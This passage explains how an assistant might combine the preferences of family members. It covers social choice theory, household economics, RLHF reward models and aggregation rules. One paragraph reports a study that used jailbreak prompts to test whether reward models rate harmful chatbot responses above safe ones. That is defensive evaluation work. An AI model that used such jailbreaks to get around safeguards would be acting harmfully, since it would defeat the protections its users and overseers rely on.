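|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | Yes | Yes | No | Track |
| Second child changes | Yes | No | No | Do not track |
| Second and third trade places | Yes | No | Yes | Track |

If the second child changes sides, the result flips. If the third child then changes sides too, the original result returns, so a model that stores only the family's answer shows no change even though two of the three people have reversed their views. This happens under any rule that satisfies List and Pettit's anonymity condition, which requires the same result when members swap their judgments. The swap still matters to the family, because the system may be sending its alerts to the second child, who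 agreed to receive them while still in favour of tracking.

The result can also change when a member leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. If the second child drops out after the original vote, the other two are tied. If the third child drops out instead, the remaining two are unanimous, and the model no longer shows that anyone objected.

A child growing up changes the family's choice more gradually. In the marijuana example, if the designer raises the weight on the teenager's utilities from 0.5 to 0.6 over the years, the house will stop alerting the parents, even if all three people feel the same as before. A written norm can also change in meaning. Suppose a parent has told the house to report bad behaviour only to the adults who live there. Once the child turns eighteen, the house should report to the child too. The parent probably never intended this, but the wording hasn't changed,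 so an assistant that checks only for amendments would miss it.

### A choice that reverses though nobody has changed

The family's choice can reverse even when its members, their views and their weights all stay the same. Suppose an assistant manages Ruth and Daniel's holiday savings. They can take a trip worth 10 points to each of them now, or one worth 13 points to each a year later. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps for each year of delay. Ruth's is 0.9 and Daniel's is 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 11.7 points to Ruth and 6.5 to Daniel, so only Ruth wants to wait. Delaying both trips by the same amount of time reduces each parent's two figures by the same proportion, so neither parent's preference changes.

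| | Earlier trip | Later trip |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, if the earlier trip is now | 10 | 11.7 |
| Daniel, if the earlier trip is now | 10 | 6.5 |
| **Sum** | **20** | **18.2** |
| Ruth, if the earlier trip is five years off | 5.90 | 6.91 |
| Daniel, if the earlier trip is five years off | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| **Sum** | **6.22** | **7.11** |

Five years ahead, an assistant that adds up the parents' utilities plans to wait for the better trip. When the earlier trip is only a year away, that trip has the higher total, 14 against 13.78, and the assistant switches to it. Daniel hardly cares about either trip when both are far off, so Ruth's patience decides the plan. As the trips get closer, he cares much more, and his impatience outweighs her patience.

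*Collective dynamic choice* (2015), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, shows that this problem is general. If members differ at all in their time preferences, a method of combining their utility functions can satisfy the Pareto condition and be time-consistent only if it simply follows one member. Time-consistent here means that the method's ranking of two plans does not depend on when the plans start or on any periods in which they are identical. Voting does not help, because non-dictatorial voting over such plans can produce cycles.

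Giving the family a single discount factor of 0.7, halfway between the parents', does not work. The proof in Jackson and Yariv's working paper, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), shows why. Suppose a plan would add 47 points of utility this year, take away 140 next year and add 100 the year after. For Ruth, it is worth 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100, which is 2. For Daniel, it is worth 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100, which is also 2. With the intermediate discount factor it is worth −2, so the assistant would reject a plan that both parents want. If the parents were equally patient, the assistant could add up their utilities without inconsistency, even if they enjoyed different things.

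Spouses often have reason to differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50 per cent longer than his. They warn that anyone who studies such a couple as a single decision-maker may find a present bias, with the couple seeming to grow more impatient as a reward gets closer. An assistant that learned from Ruth and Daniel's joint choices could make the same mistake and treat them as an impulsive family in need of self-control. It might then offer to lock their savings away, which is what Ruth already wanted.

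Jackson and Yariv (2014) also ran an experiment, reported in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, in which 60 people made choices for groups whose members had artificial discount factors. In one choice, an early payment was worth 105 to each of two members, and a later payment was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. A second choice delayed both payments by one period, so the earlier payment was worth 21 and 95 to the two members and the later one 6 and 130. More than a third of the participants chose the earlier payment in the first case and the later one in the second, which were the options with the higher total value. Over all the relevant choices, three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

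### Whether the group has to break its plans

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the experiment did not test whether people abandon plans. Each participant made one-off choices, and nobody later asked whether they still wanted to follow an earlier decision. The results show the weaker finding that people choose differently for near and distant dates.

They also argue that the theorem assumes too much. It requires the group to rank plans the same way whatever the delay, and to use the same ranking every year. A group that gives up the second requirement can keep to its plans if its members' weights change over time. After *t* years, a member with starting weight *w* and discount factor *β* must have a weight proportional to *w* × *β*ᵗ.

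If Ruth and Daniel start with equal weights, Ruth has about 95 per cent of the weight after five years. Waiting for the better trip is then worth about 11.4 points and going at once is worth 10, so the assistant keeps to its original plan. But it also gives Ruth 95 per cent of the weight in every other decision it makes that year.

Millner and Heal defend such weights with a story about twin sisters who inherit a fortune at 60 and receive equal shares. Ada spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who gave the sisters equal weight at 70 would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed spending her share. Millner and Heal also cite a study by Adams and colleagues of household spending, which found considerable support for shifting weights.

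The story is persuasive because Ada has already benefited. But the formula reduces an impatient member's weight as time passes, whether or not that person has received anything. If no trip is possible in the first five years, Daniel loses almost all his influence without ever getting his way. A fairer assistant would track what each parent has received.

Millner and Heal think constant weights more plausibly describe groups whose membership changes, such as successive generations deciding how to spend a country's oil revenue. The people in charge at any time will weigh their own views afresh, and earlier members are no longer there to object. A company board that has replaced most of its directors is in a similar position, so a machine that represents the company should allow for the possibility that the new board will drop an old plan.

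For a couple, it may be best for the assistant to raise the problem early. If it stores each parent's discount factor separately, it can predict that its plan will not last and ask whether they want to commit to the later trip. The question isn't neutral, since a commitment favours Ruth and keeping the choice open favours Daniel. But asking early at least lets them decide together, rather than leaving the outcome to the assistant's calculation.

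### Rules for updating the model

A designer who stops assuming that values are fixed needs rules for when the model should change. Four methods are available, and they solve different problems.

| Device | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated models | Record who held each view and when | Create a history that one member could use against another |
| Expiry | Stops applying a view after a set time unless its holder renews it | Favours whoever prefers the default |
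| Renewed elicitation | Asks each member again | Can mistake wavering for a change of mind |
| Withdrawal | Lets any member remove their support at once | Can leave someone without protection |

The other devices depend on models with dated entries. If the record shows that Ruth rejected the camera in March and accepted it in April, the assistant can ask what happened in between. Dates also show when two of the adult children swap positions. But a record of everything each parent has thought about discipline would be valuable evidence in a custody dispute, so the designer should delete old entries once they no longer serve a purpose.

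Expiry works well for changes that the designer can foresee. Norms about a minor could lapse on the child's eighteenth birthday, and a couple's joint norms could lapse if one of them moves out. For other norms, the designer has to choose a period and decide what happens when it ends. If the house stops recording when the norm expires, a parent who dislikes the camera can end the recording by refusing to renew the norm, but if the house keeps recording, the expiry has no effect.

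The assistant can detect changes that nobody predicted if it asks each member again separately, but it has to allow for unstable answers. A person who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will seem to have changed their mind the other 14 per cent. If the assistant waits for two contrary answers in a row, and the answers are independent, this false alarm rate falls to about 2 per cent. Waiting can also delay the detection of real changes, because someone who has changed their mind will give contrary answers the first two times they are asked only about 74 per cent of the time. Asking again doesn't help with the holiday savings, since Ruth and Daniel would give the same answers every year, so there the assistant has to check its own method of adding up their answers.

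Withdrawal protects a member who cannot wait for the next questionnaire, but it requires the model to record who supplied each norm. With a single joint document, a parent who withdrew would also cancel the other parent's norms. Withdrawal is safest when it makes the machine do less, as when a teenager withdraws consent to a camera in their bedroom and the camera goes off. It is more dangerous for the mother with dementia, who might leave the house without anyone knowing if any one of her children could cancel the night-time alerts immediately. A better rule would remove the withdrawing child's views from the model at once but keep the alerts running until the other two children decide what to do.

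## Fitting one preference model to a group's pooled choices

An assistant can ask each member again, or let one withdraw, only if it knows whose view it has stored. An assistant that learns from a shared account often doesn't know. It fits one utility function to the family's purchases, settings and answers, as if one person had made every choice. Economists modelled household spending this way for decades, and their tests show what such a model captures. Machine learning researchers have since worked out what a model learns from many strangers' pooled judgments.

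### The household as one consumer

For most of the twentieth century, economists modelled each household with a single utility function, as Blundell, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Gender Inequality in Expenditure*. In this unitary model, the household buys whatever maximises that function within its budget. Paul Samuelson defended the model in 1956 by assuming that family members reach a consensus about what to maximise.

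Gary Becker offered a different defence in 1974, based on an altruistic head of the family. Suppose a father earns 80, his son earns nothing, and the father gives him 20. If the government takes 5 from the father and pays it to the son, the father can cut his gift to 15, leaving both with what they had before. The father's preferences determine how the whole family spends, even if the son cares only about himself.

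Both defences imply that a family's spending depends only on its total income, whichever member receives the money. Economists call this income pooling. If it holds, a government can't help children by paying a benefit to their mother instead of their father.

The United Kingdom provided a test in the late 1970s, when it moved a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives. Families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Clothing is useful evidence because a survey can record whom it is for. Married couples without children, who had no allowance to move, showed no similar shift, which suggests that a change in fashion was not the cause.

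A later British reform had a comparable effect. Before 2003, the male partner could generally claim all of a couple's tax credits. The new system split the payments and gave the child-related part to the main carer. *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* (2014) reports that low-income couples with children then spent considerably more on some goods for children.

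Income pooling also fails where no reform has taken place. *Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994) found that the amount childless Canadian couples spent on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on the couple's lifetime wealth. Duflo's lecture notes *Testing Household Models* (2008) add divorce laws and marriage markets as possible influences. A divorce law can change what a wife would have if she left, even if the couple's income and tastes stay the same. Duflo's earlier research in South Africa found that girls were better nourished when a woman in the household received a pension, but not when a man did.

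Paying the mother instead of the father does not always change the outcome. Benhassine and colleagues (2015) reported a randomised experiment in Morocco in which families received a small grant labelled as support for education. The grant raised school attendance about as much whether the mother or the father received it. The parents may already have agreed about schooling, or the grant may have been too small to change either parent's influence.

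Money paid to a mother does not necessarily go to her children. One estimate for Britain is that parents spent more than half of an extra pound of child benefit on alcohol, but only when the benefit changed unexpectedly, perhaps because parents normally shield their children from such changes. The evidence against income pooling is fairly strong, but it does not support a simple rule about what mothers and fathers want.

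### A test based on prices

In *Collective and unitary models*, Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2006) argue that income pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a unitary model, which treats a household as one consumer. They propose calling a household unitary if its purchases satisfy the Slutsky conditions, which follow from a single consumer maximising a utility function.

One of these conditions is symmetry. Suppose the household receives just enough money to make up for any price rise. Raising the price of coffee by a penny must then change how much tea it buys by the same amount that raising the price of tea by a penny changes how much coffee it buys.

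If Ruth's influence depends only on her share of the couple's income, she and Daniel pass the price test as long as that share stays the same, because they maximise a fixed mixture of their two utilities. They would still spend differently if some of her income went to him. But suppose her influence depends on the price of childcare, not on who receives the income, because cheap childcare would make it easier for her to leave. The couple then pool their income but can still fail the price test.

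Browning and Chiappori applied the price test to Canadian spending surveys in 1998. People who lived alone passed, but couples failed. This suggests that the mistake was treating two people as one. If single people had failed too, the theory of the consumer might have been at fault instead.

### The collective model and its weights

The collective model, which Chiappori developed from 1988, gives each household member a separate utility function and assumes only that the household reaches a Pareto-optimal result. The version in the textbook *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) also lets each partner's utility depend on what the other consumes, so it covers partners who enjoy each other's pleasures or dislike each other's smoking.

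Such a household acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The sum has the same form as Harsanyi's, but these weights describe how much influence each member has, whether or not they deserve it. The weights can change with prices, incomes or anything else that affects the members' bargaining positions.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have £100 a month for their child's activities. Ruth would spend £80 on music and £20 on sport, and Daniel would do the reverse. With a standard logarithmic utility function, the couple's spending is the weighted average of what each would choose. If Ruth's weight is 0.75, they spend 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20, or £65, on music. Two other couples could also spend £65 on music.

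| | First parent's choice for music | Second parent's choice | First parent's weight | Actual spending on music | Spending if that weight falls by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Daniel | £80 | £20 | 0.75 | £65 | £50 |
| Second couple | £100 | £30 | 0.5 | £65 | £47.50 |
| Third couple | £65 | £65 | Any | £65 | £65 |

An assistant that receives only the spending records fits the same utility function to all three couples. Only the third couple includes someone who wants to spend £65 on music. If the assistant refuses Daniel's request for football lessons because "the family" prefers music, it turns Ruth's stronger bargaining position into a rule. If Ruth then loses her job and some of her influence, the assistant will keep applying the old balance after the couple have abandoned it.

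More spending records of the same kind would not help. Blundell and colleagues explain that household surveys record most spending for the household as a whole and only some of it, such as clothing, by person. They estimate the woman's share of all spending on the adults in a couple by combining the figures for men's and women's clothing with an assumption about how similar people's preferences are.

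Blundell and colleagues estimate that women's share of spending in Great Britain rose between 1978 and 2019 by 12 percentage points for mothers and 13 for women without children, bringing women roughly level with men. In these models, a member who gains weight in the household's sum generally gets a larger share of spending, though the weight and the share are not the same.

Part of the change came from women's better education, higher relative wages and receipt of child benefit. The share that went to a woman with given characteristics also changed. For women without children, both influences raised the average share until about 1995. After that, their characteristics kept improving, but a woman with the same characteristics received a smaller share, so the average in 2019 was no higher than in 1995. Mothers' average share hardly changed before 2007, and its later rise is not statistically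 significant. The surveys covered different households each year, so the figures cannot show how influence shifted within any one marriage.

A machine trained on British household spending in 1978 would have learned "family preferences" that partly reflected women's smaller share at the time, and the fitted utility function would not have shown that this part was temporary.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers mostly collect data from strangers rather than families, but they pool it in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices to score responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

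The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers *a* is

*e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has a probability of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

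The formula allows for one person whose choices vary. Someone who picks *a* six times out of ten presumably finds the two responses nearly equal. But if five people share an account, the same 60 per cent may mean that three always prefer *a* and two always prefer *b*. The model fits the same small gap in scores to both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model, such as who made the choice, what instructions they were following or what day it was. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families. Suppose 80 per cent of the users are richer and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, while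 for the others it is worth 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points to the average user, but most users prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

### Why pooled choices produce a Borda count

Fitted scores rank options by how often people prefer each one to a random rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds when the data contain hidden context. This ranking is called the Borda count. With three options, it amounts to giving an option two points for each first place and one for each second place.

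Suppose five relatives are choosing among three holidays, *x*, *y* and *z*. Three rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, and two rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. If each first place earns two points, each second place one and each third place none, *y* wins with 7 points to 6 for *x* and 2 for *z*, even though three of the five relatives prefer *x* to *y*.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the relatives' choices, with each pair compared equally often, scores *y* about 0.31 above *x* and *x* about 1.24 above *z*, but its predictions are wrong for every pair.

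| Comparison | Relatives who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *x* or *y* | 60% | 42% |
| *x* or *z* | 60% | 78% |
| *y* or *z* | 100% | 82% |

The model's totals are still correct. Holiday *x* wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival, which adds up to 120, and the model's 42 and 78 also add up to 120. The proof of the theorem relies on this match. If the model predicts too few wins for an option, raising the option's score makes the data more probable, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. Training therefore stops only when every option's predicted total matches its actual total. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must follow the order of the actual totals. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of totals back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

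A family might be happy with *y*, since nobody ranks it last, whereas two relatives rank *x* last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and that critics object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. The relatives could reasonably choose such a rule, but here it follows from the training formula without their choosing it. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe training objectives in general as implicit aggregation rules.

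A small change in how the designer prepares the data changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. A model trained on those majority choices ranks options by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. Holiday *x* beats both of its rivals by three votes to two, so the relatives would go there instead.

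The scores also depend on which questions the assistant asks. Suppose it draws the options for each comparison at random, and *x* and *y* come up equally often. Then *y* scores higher only if *z* makes up more than a fifth of the draws. If *z* comes up less often than that, *x* scores higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more answers in the same proportions does not remove this dependence.

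Members who understand the system can exploit it. If two of the relatives who prefer *x* falsely rank *y* last, *y* drops to 5 points and *x* wins with 6. A parent who knows how the assistant works might therefore claim to hate the other parent's favourite option.

### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Pooled comparisons cannot reliably identify the option with the highest average utility, which a designer might want. Suppose the relatives choose only between *x* and *y*, and each always picks the one they like better. The assistant records three votes for *x* and two for *y*. If the three gain 1 point each from *x* and the two gain 10 each from *y*, then *y* has the higher average utility. The votes would be the same if the three gained 10 each and the two gained 1 each, but *x* would then have the higher average.

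Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem remains even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to a wide range of models in which people's choices partly reflect chance. It also showed that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot from comparisons without a separate reward model, follows the Borda count.

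In one of their examples, a chatbot writes summaries for three equally common types of user. The first type rates a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second reverses the ratings for long and short. The third rates the medium summary 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average rating of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. But if users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick the medium summary in 50.3 per cent of its comparisons and each of the others in slightly less than half. DPO therefore favours the medium summary, although no type rates it above 1.

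Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated ratings for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of each group and "not at all likely" had the highest average rating. Modestly changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons produced a different Borda winner. These ratings come from a statistical model of the answers, so the example shows that the problem can arise with realistic data, but not how often it occurs in deployed chatbots.

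Knowing who made which choice has limited benefit. If the data contain pairs of comparisons by the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, a DPO-style method can find the policy with the best average, but they prove that any such method must ignore the comparisons on which the types disagree. Their alternative is to train separate reward models, which requires more training and storage.

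The number of responses people compare at once also matters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for asking about three at a time. Asking only about pairs can hide a group's natural compromise. Suppose half of a large family rank three holidays *x*, *y*, *z* and the other half rank them *z*, *y*, *x*. In a second family, half rank them *x*, *z*, *y* and the other half *y*, *z*, *x*. Both families split evenly on every pair, but the natural compromise is *y* in the first and *z* in the second. Telling the families apart is possible from full rankings but not from anonymous answers about pairs.

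### Keeping a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a spread for each option, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. In the earlier hall camera example, Ruth's and Daniel's original ratings were far apart for having the camera and close together for having none. A good distributional model would therefore give having the camera a wide spread and having none a narrow one.

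They tested the method on a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the more harmless. They trained reward models on each half of the data and on the whole dataset, without indicating whether each choice was made for helpfulness or harmlessness. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and checked whether each standard reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

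| Training data | Standard model prefers the harmful response | Standard model picks the more helpful response | Variation explained (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column, from the distributional model with a mean and a spread, gives the share of variation in scores that depends on the responses themselves. The rest comes from hidden context. The fall to 0.53 shows that the model detected a conflict in the pooled data, although its inputs did not indicate that there were two aims.

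A cautious designer can then judge each response by the low end of its range of scores. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the lowest 1 per cent in the version with fixed scores, the model scored the harmful response higher in 13.4 per cent of jailbreaks, down from 32.1 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent.

This caution suits a chatbot asked for dangerous instructions, but in a family it would give the most power to whoever objects most strongly, whatever their reason. The spread also does not identify the objector, and it may come from one parent who keeps changing their mind. The theorem about averages still applies to this method, so the middle of the learned range may differ from the family's true average.

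### A prediction for each person

Other researchers keep track of who gave each answer. Much of this work concerns annotators, the people who label text for machine learning, for instance as offensive or harmless. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works and sorts the models into three types.

The oldest type of model assumes that every item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. If two parents regularly call a joke offensive and their teenager calls it harmless, the model will tend to rate the teenager as an unreliable judge. That may be right for a question with a correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, but when the members differ in their values, the model assumes without justification that one answer is correct.

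A second type of model has a shared component that learns what the text is about and a separate predictor for each annotator that learns how that person reacts to it. A third type represents each annotator by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model combines with a representation of the text. This works better than separate predictors when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items. Separate predictors seem practical for a household, since there are few people and each may use the assistant for years.

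A model of one person can still use data from others. According to Xu and Jurgens, partial pooling often works best. It treats annotators as different members of one population, so the model relies on what they have in common until it has enough evidence about each person. Xu and Jurgens also warn that group membership is a poor guide to an individual's judgments on many tasks. An assistant that fills gaps in a teenager's record with the views of a typical teenager may be wrong about what that teenager thinks.

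Some reward models now adapt to individuals too. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the scores depend on it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of conflicting groups as separate objectives and looks for Pareto-optimal policies.

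These methods do not work equally well for everyone. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings on 46 English-language datasets. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others who had rated the same text, then compared this with the size of the algorithms' errors for that annotator.

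The errors were larger for people who disagreed more. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5 per cent of its maximum (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.6 to 3.3 per cent). On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds about 250 to the mean squared error. The number of ratings a person gave made no significant difference to the error.

A teenager who usually disagrees with both parents might therefore get the least accurate model in the house, even after answering as many questions as the parents. The study can't establish why. Some of the annotators who disagreed may have been careless, which would also make them hard to predict, and Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test the effect of collecting more data from one person. The measure also can't distinguish between the two members of a couple, because each disagrees with the other equally often.

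### The case for preserving disagreement

An accurate model of each person is of little use if a later step discards the differences between them. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) call it perspectival homogenization when any part of a system's development unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. Majority voting can remove a minority's view completely, while averaging usually leaves it some influence. Disagreement may also be lost earlier, when a designer decides whom to ask, or later, when the documentation reports only the combined result.

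They argue that this makes systems less accurate as well as less fair, because the people in the minority may know the most about the question. For example, some models wrongly mark posts in African American English as toxic. In a household, the teenager may be the only one who can tell whether a classmate's message is a threat or a joke. If the assistant follows a two-to-one majority against the teenager, it discards its best evidence.

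Fazelpour and Fleisher do not claim that all disagreement is valuable, and preserving it takes time and can make communication harder. They also suggest collecting people's reasons along with their verdicts. This would help with the new school, which Ruth and Daniel both favoured for opposite reasons. A log of the family's choices would not be nearly enough. The assistant would at least have to ask who was answering, record which options that person had seen, and leave room for a reason.

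## Modelling each member and combining the results by a rule

An assistant that knows who gave each answer can model each family member separately and combine their views only when it has to make a decision. It asks each person about a range of cases and fits a model to that person's answers. When a new case comes up, it uses the models to predict how each member would rate or rank the options, then combines the predictions with an aggregation rule.

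The designer could instead merge the models in advance. Designers of group recommender systems, which choose films or music for several people at once, face the same choice. Judith Masthoff, who has surveyed that field, distinguishes between combining people's profiles and combining the predictions a system makes from each profile.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the three adult children must decide whether the camera in their mother's hall should blur its pictures. Blurring would be one point better for privacy and one point worse for safety. The first child gives privacy a weight of 9 and safety a weight of 1. The other two each give privacy 3 and safety 5. If the system predicts each child's view and holds a vote, blurring loses by two to one. If it averages the profiles first, privacy gets a weight of 5 and safety about 3.7, so the camera blurs its pictures.

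When every score is a weighted sum of features, as here, averaging the members' profiles always leads to the same choice as adding up their scores. A designer who averages the profiles has therefore adopted the sum as the aggregation rule, perhaps without noticing. The system can't switch to a vote later unless it has kept each member's model.

### From self-driving cars to food donations

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) separately models 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. This website shows a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. The paper describes each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians and whether they were crossing legally. It uses about 18 million answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature.

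They then averaged the weights from the individual models into a single model, because a car about to crash has no time to consult a million models. If every technical and legal way of settling the matter had failed, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

To test how much the merging mattered, Noothigattu and colleagues also applied the Borda count to rankings drawn from the individual models. In 3,000 test cases, the two methods picked the same outcome 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This agreement does little to show whether the individual models were accurate. Each person had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, it took 30 answers per voter to get the group's choice right 84.3 per cent of the time.

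The results are also a poor guide to families, which have only a few members. In the simulations, the averaged model matched the individual models better as the number of voters grew.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the models have been averaged. In the averaged model, people's rankings are random variations around one set of scores. If one option has a higher score than another, any ranking that puts it above the other is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Most common voting rules, including the Borda count, therefore make the highest-scoring option a winner. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the result to other ways of defining the better option, including majority preference. The rules give the same result because averaging has already replaced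 the voters' different views with one view and some noise. The adult children's separate models still give different answers about the camera, so the result there depends on the rule.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging affects a minority. They assume two groups, each with uniform views, and represent each group's weights as an arrow. The groups disagree more often as the angle between the arrows widens, on about half of all pairs of options at 90 degrees and about five-sixths at 150. A minority wins a smaller fraction of these disputes than its share of the population, and that fraction shrinks as the disagreement grows. Their formulas imply that a teenager who makes up a third of a family with two like-minded parents would win about 30 per cent of disputes at 90 degrees, 25 per cent at 120 and 16 per cent at 150.

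Noothigattu and his co-author Ariel Procaccia also helped to build a system that keeps the models separate until the decision. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of how the charity should weigh fairness against efficiency. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda count. Staff receive the recommendations with explanations and make the decision.

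When tested on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the charity's dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt that their models represented them and that the combined system was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues report that many participants answered up to 100 questions, and that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. A parent might answer 100 questions about one recurring decision, but is unlikely to do so for everything a smart home controls.

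Modelling stakeholders separately does not by itself separate the members within each stakeholder. In WeBuildAI, for example, some participants spoke for organisations. If a food pantry's staff disagreed about long delivery routes, whoever answered the questions would still have represented the whole pantry.

More recent research has also applied the approach to chatbots. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start from preferences estimated for each person or group and ask how to combine them. They test their methods on human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine.

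### Comparing the rules

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are choosing a summer activity for their child. Ruth rates a sailing camp 10, a stay with the grandparents 5 and a local day camp 7. Daniel rates them 2, 5 and 4.

| Rule | Sailing camp | Grandparents | Day camp | Choice | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (Ruth, Daniel) | 10, 2 | 5, 5 | 7, 4 | | |
| Sum | 12 | 10 | 11 | Sailing camp | One point means the same to both parents |
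| Highest minimum | 2 | 5 | 4 | Grandparents | The same rating means the same level of satisfaction |
| Product | 20 | 25 | 28 | Day camp | Zero is what each parent gets if they fail to agree |
| Highest sum with no rating below 3 | Ruled out | 10 | 11 | Day camp | Points and the limit of 3 both mean the same to both parents |
| Borda count | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie | Only rankings matter |
| Each parent strikes out one option | Daniel strikes it out | Ruth strikes it out | Remains | Day camp | Only each parent's last choice matters |
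| Lottery between the parents' favourites | 50% | 50% | 0% | Left to chance | Only each parent's first choice matters |

The parents rank the three options in exactly opposite orders, so rules that use only full rankings treat all three alike. Ratings contain more information, which lets a designer avoid the limits of Arrow's theorem, but that information is useful only if the designer can say what the numbers mean.

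The size of each person's units can change the result. If Daniel had used a scale up to 30, his ratings would be 6, 15 and 12, and the grandparents would win with 20 points, against 19 for the day camp and 16 for the sailing camp. Adding the same number to all of Daniel's ratings would not change the ranking, because it depends only on the differences between the options' totals.

Choosing the highest minimum requires comparing levels. The assistant must know that Daniel, who rates the day camp 4, would be worse off with that choice than either parent would be with the grandparents, but it doesn't need to know by how much. The rule protects whoever would do worst but ignores everyone else. Even if Ruth rated the day camp 1,000, the assistant would send the child to the grandparents to raise Daniel's rating from 4 to 5.

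The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It doesn't require a common unit, because tripling all of Daniel's ratings triples every product and leaves the winner the same. The rule multiplies the parents' gains over a fallback, which is what happens if they can't agree. In the table, the fallback is worth 0 to both. If Ruth could arrange something on her own that she rated 5, her gains would be 5 for the sailing camp, 0 for the grandparents and 2 for the day camp. The products would be 10, 0 and 8, and the sailing camp would win. Because a parent with good alternatives gets more from this rule, it is a reasonable forecast of how a couple would bargain but less obviously a fair way to settle their disputes.

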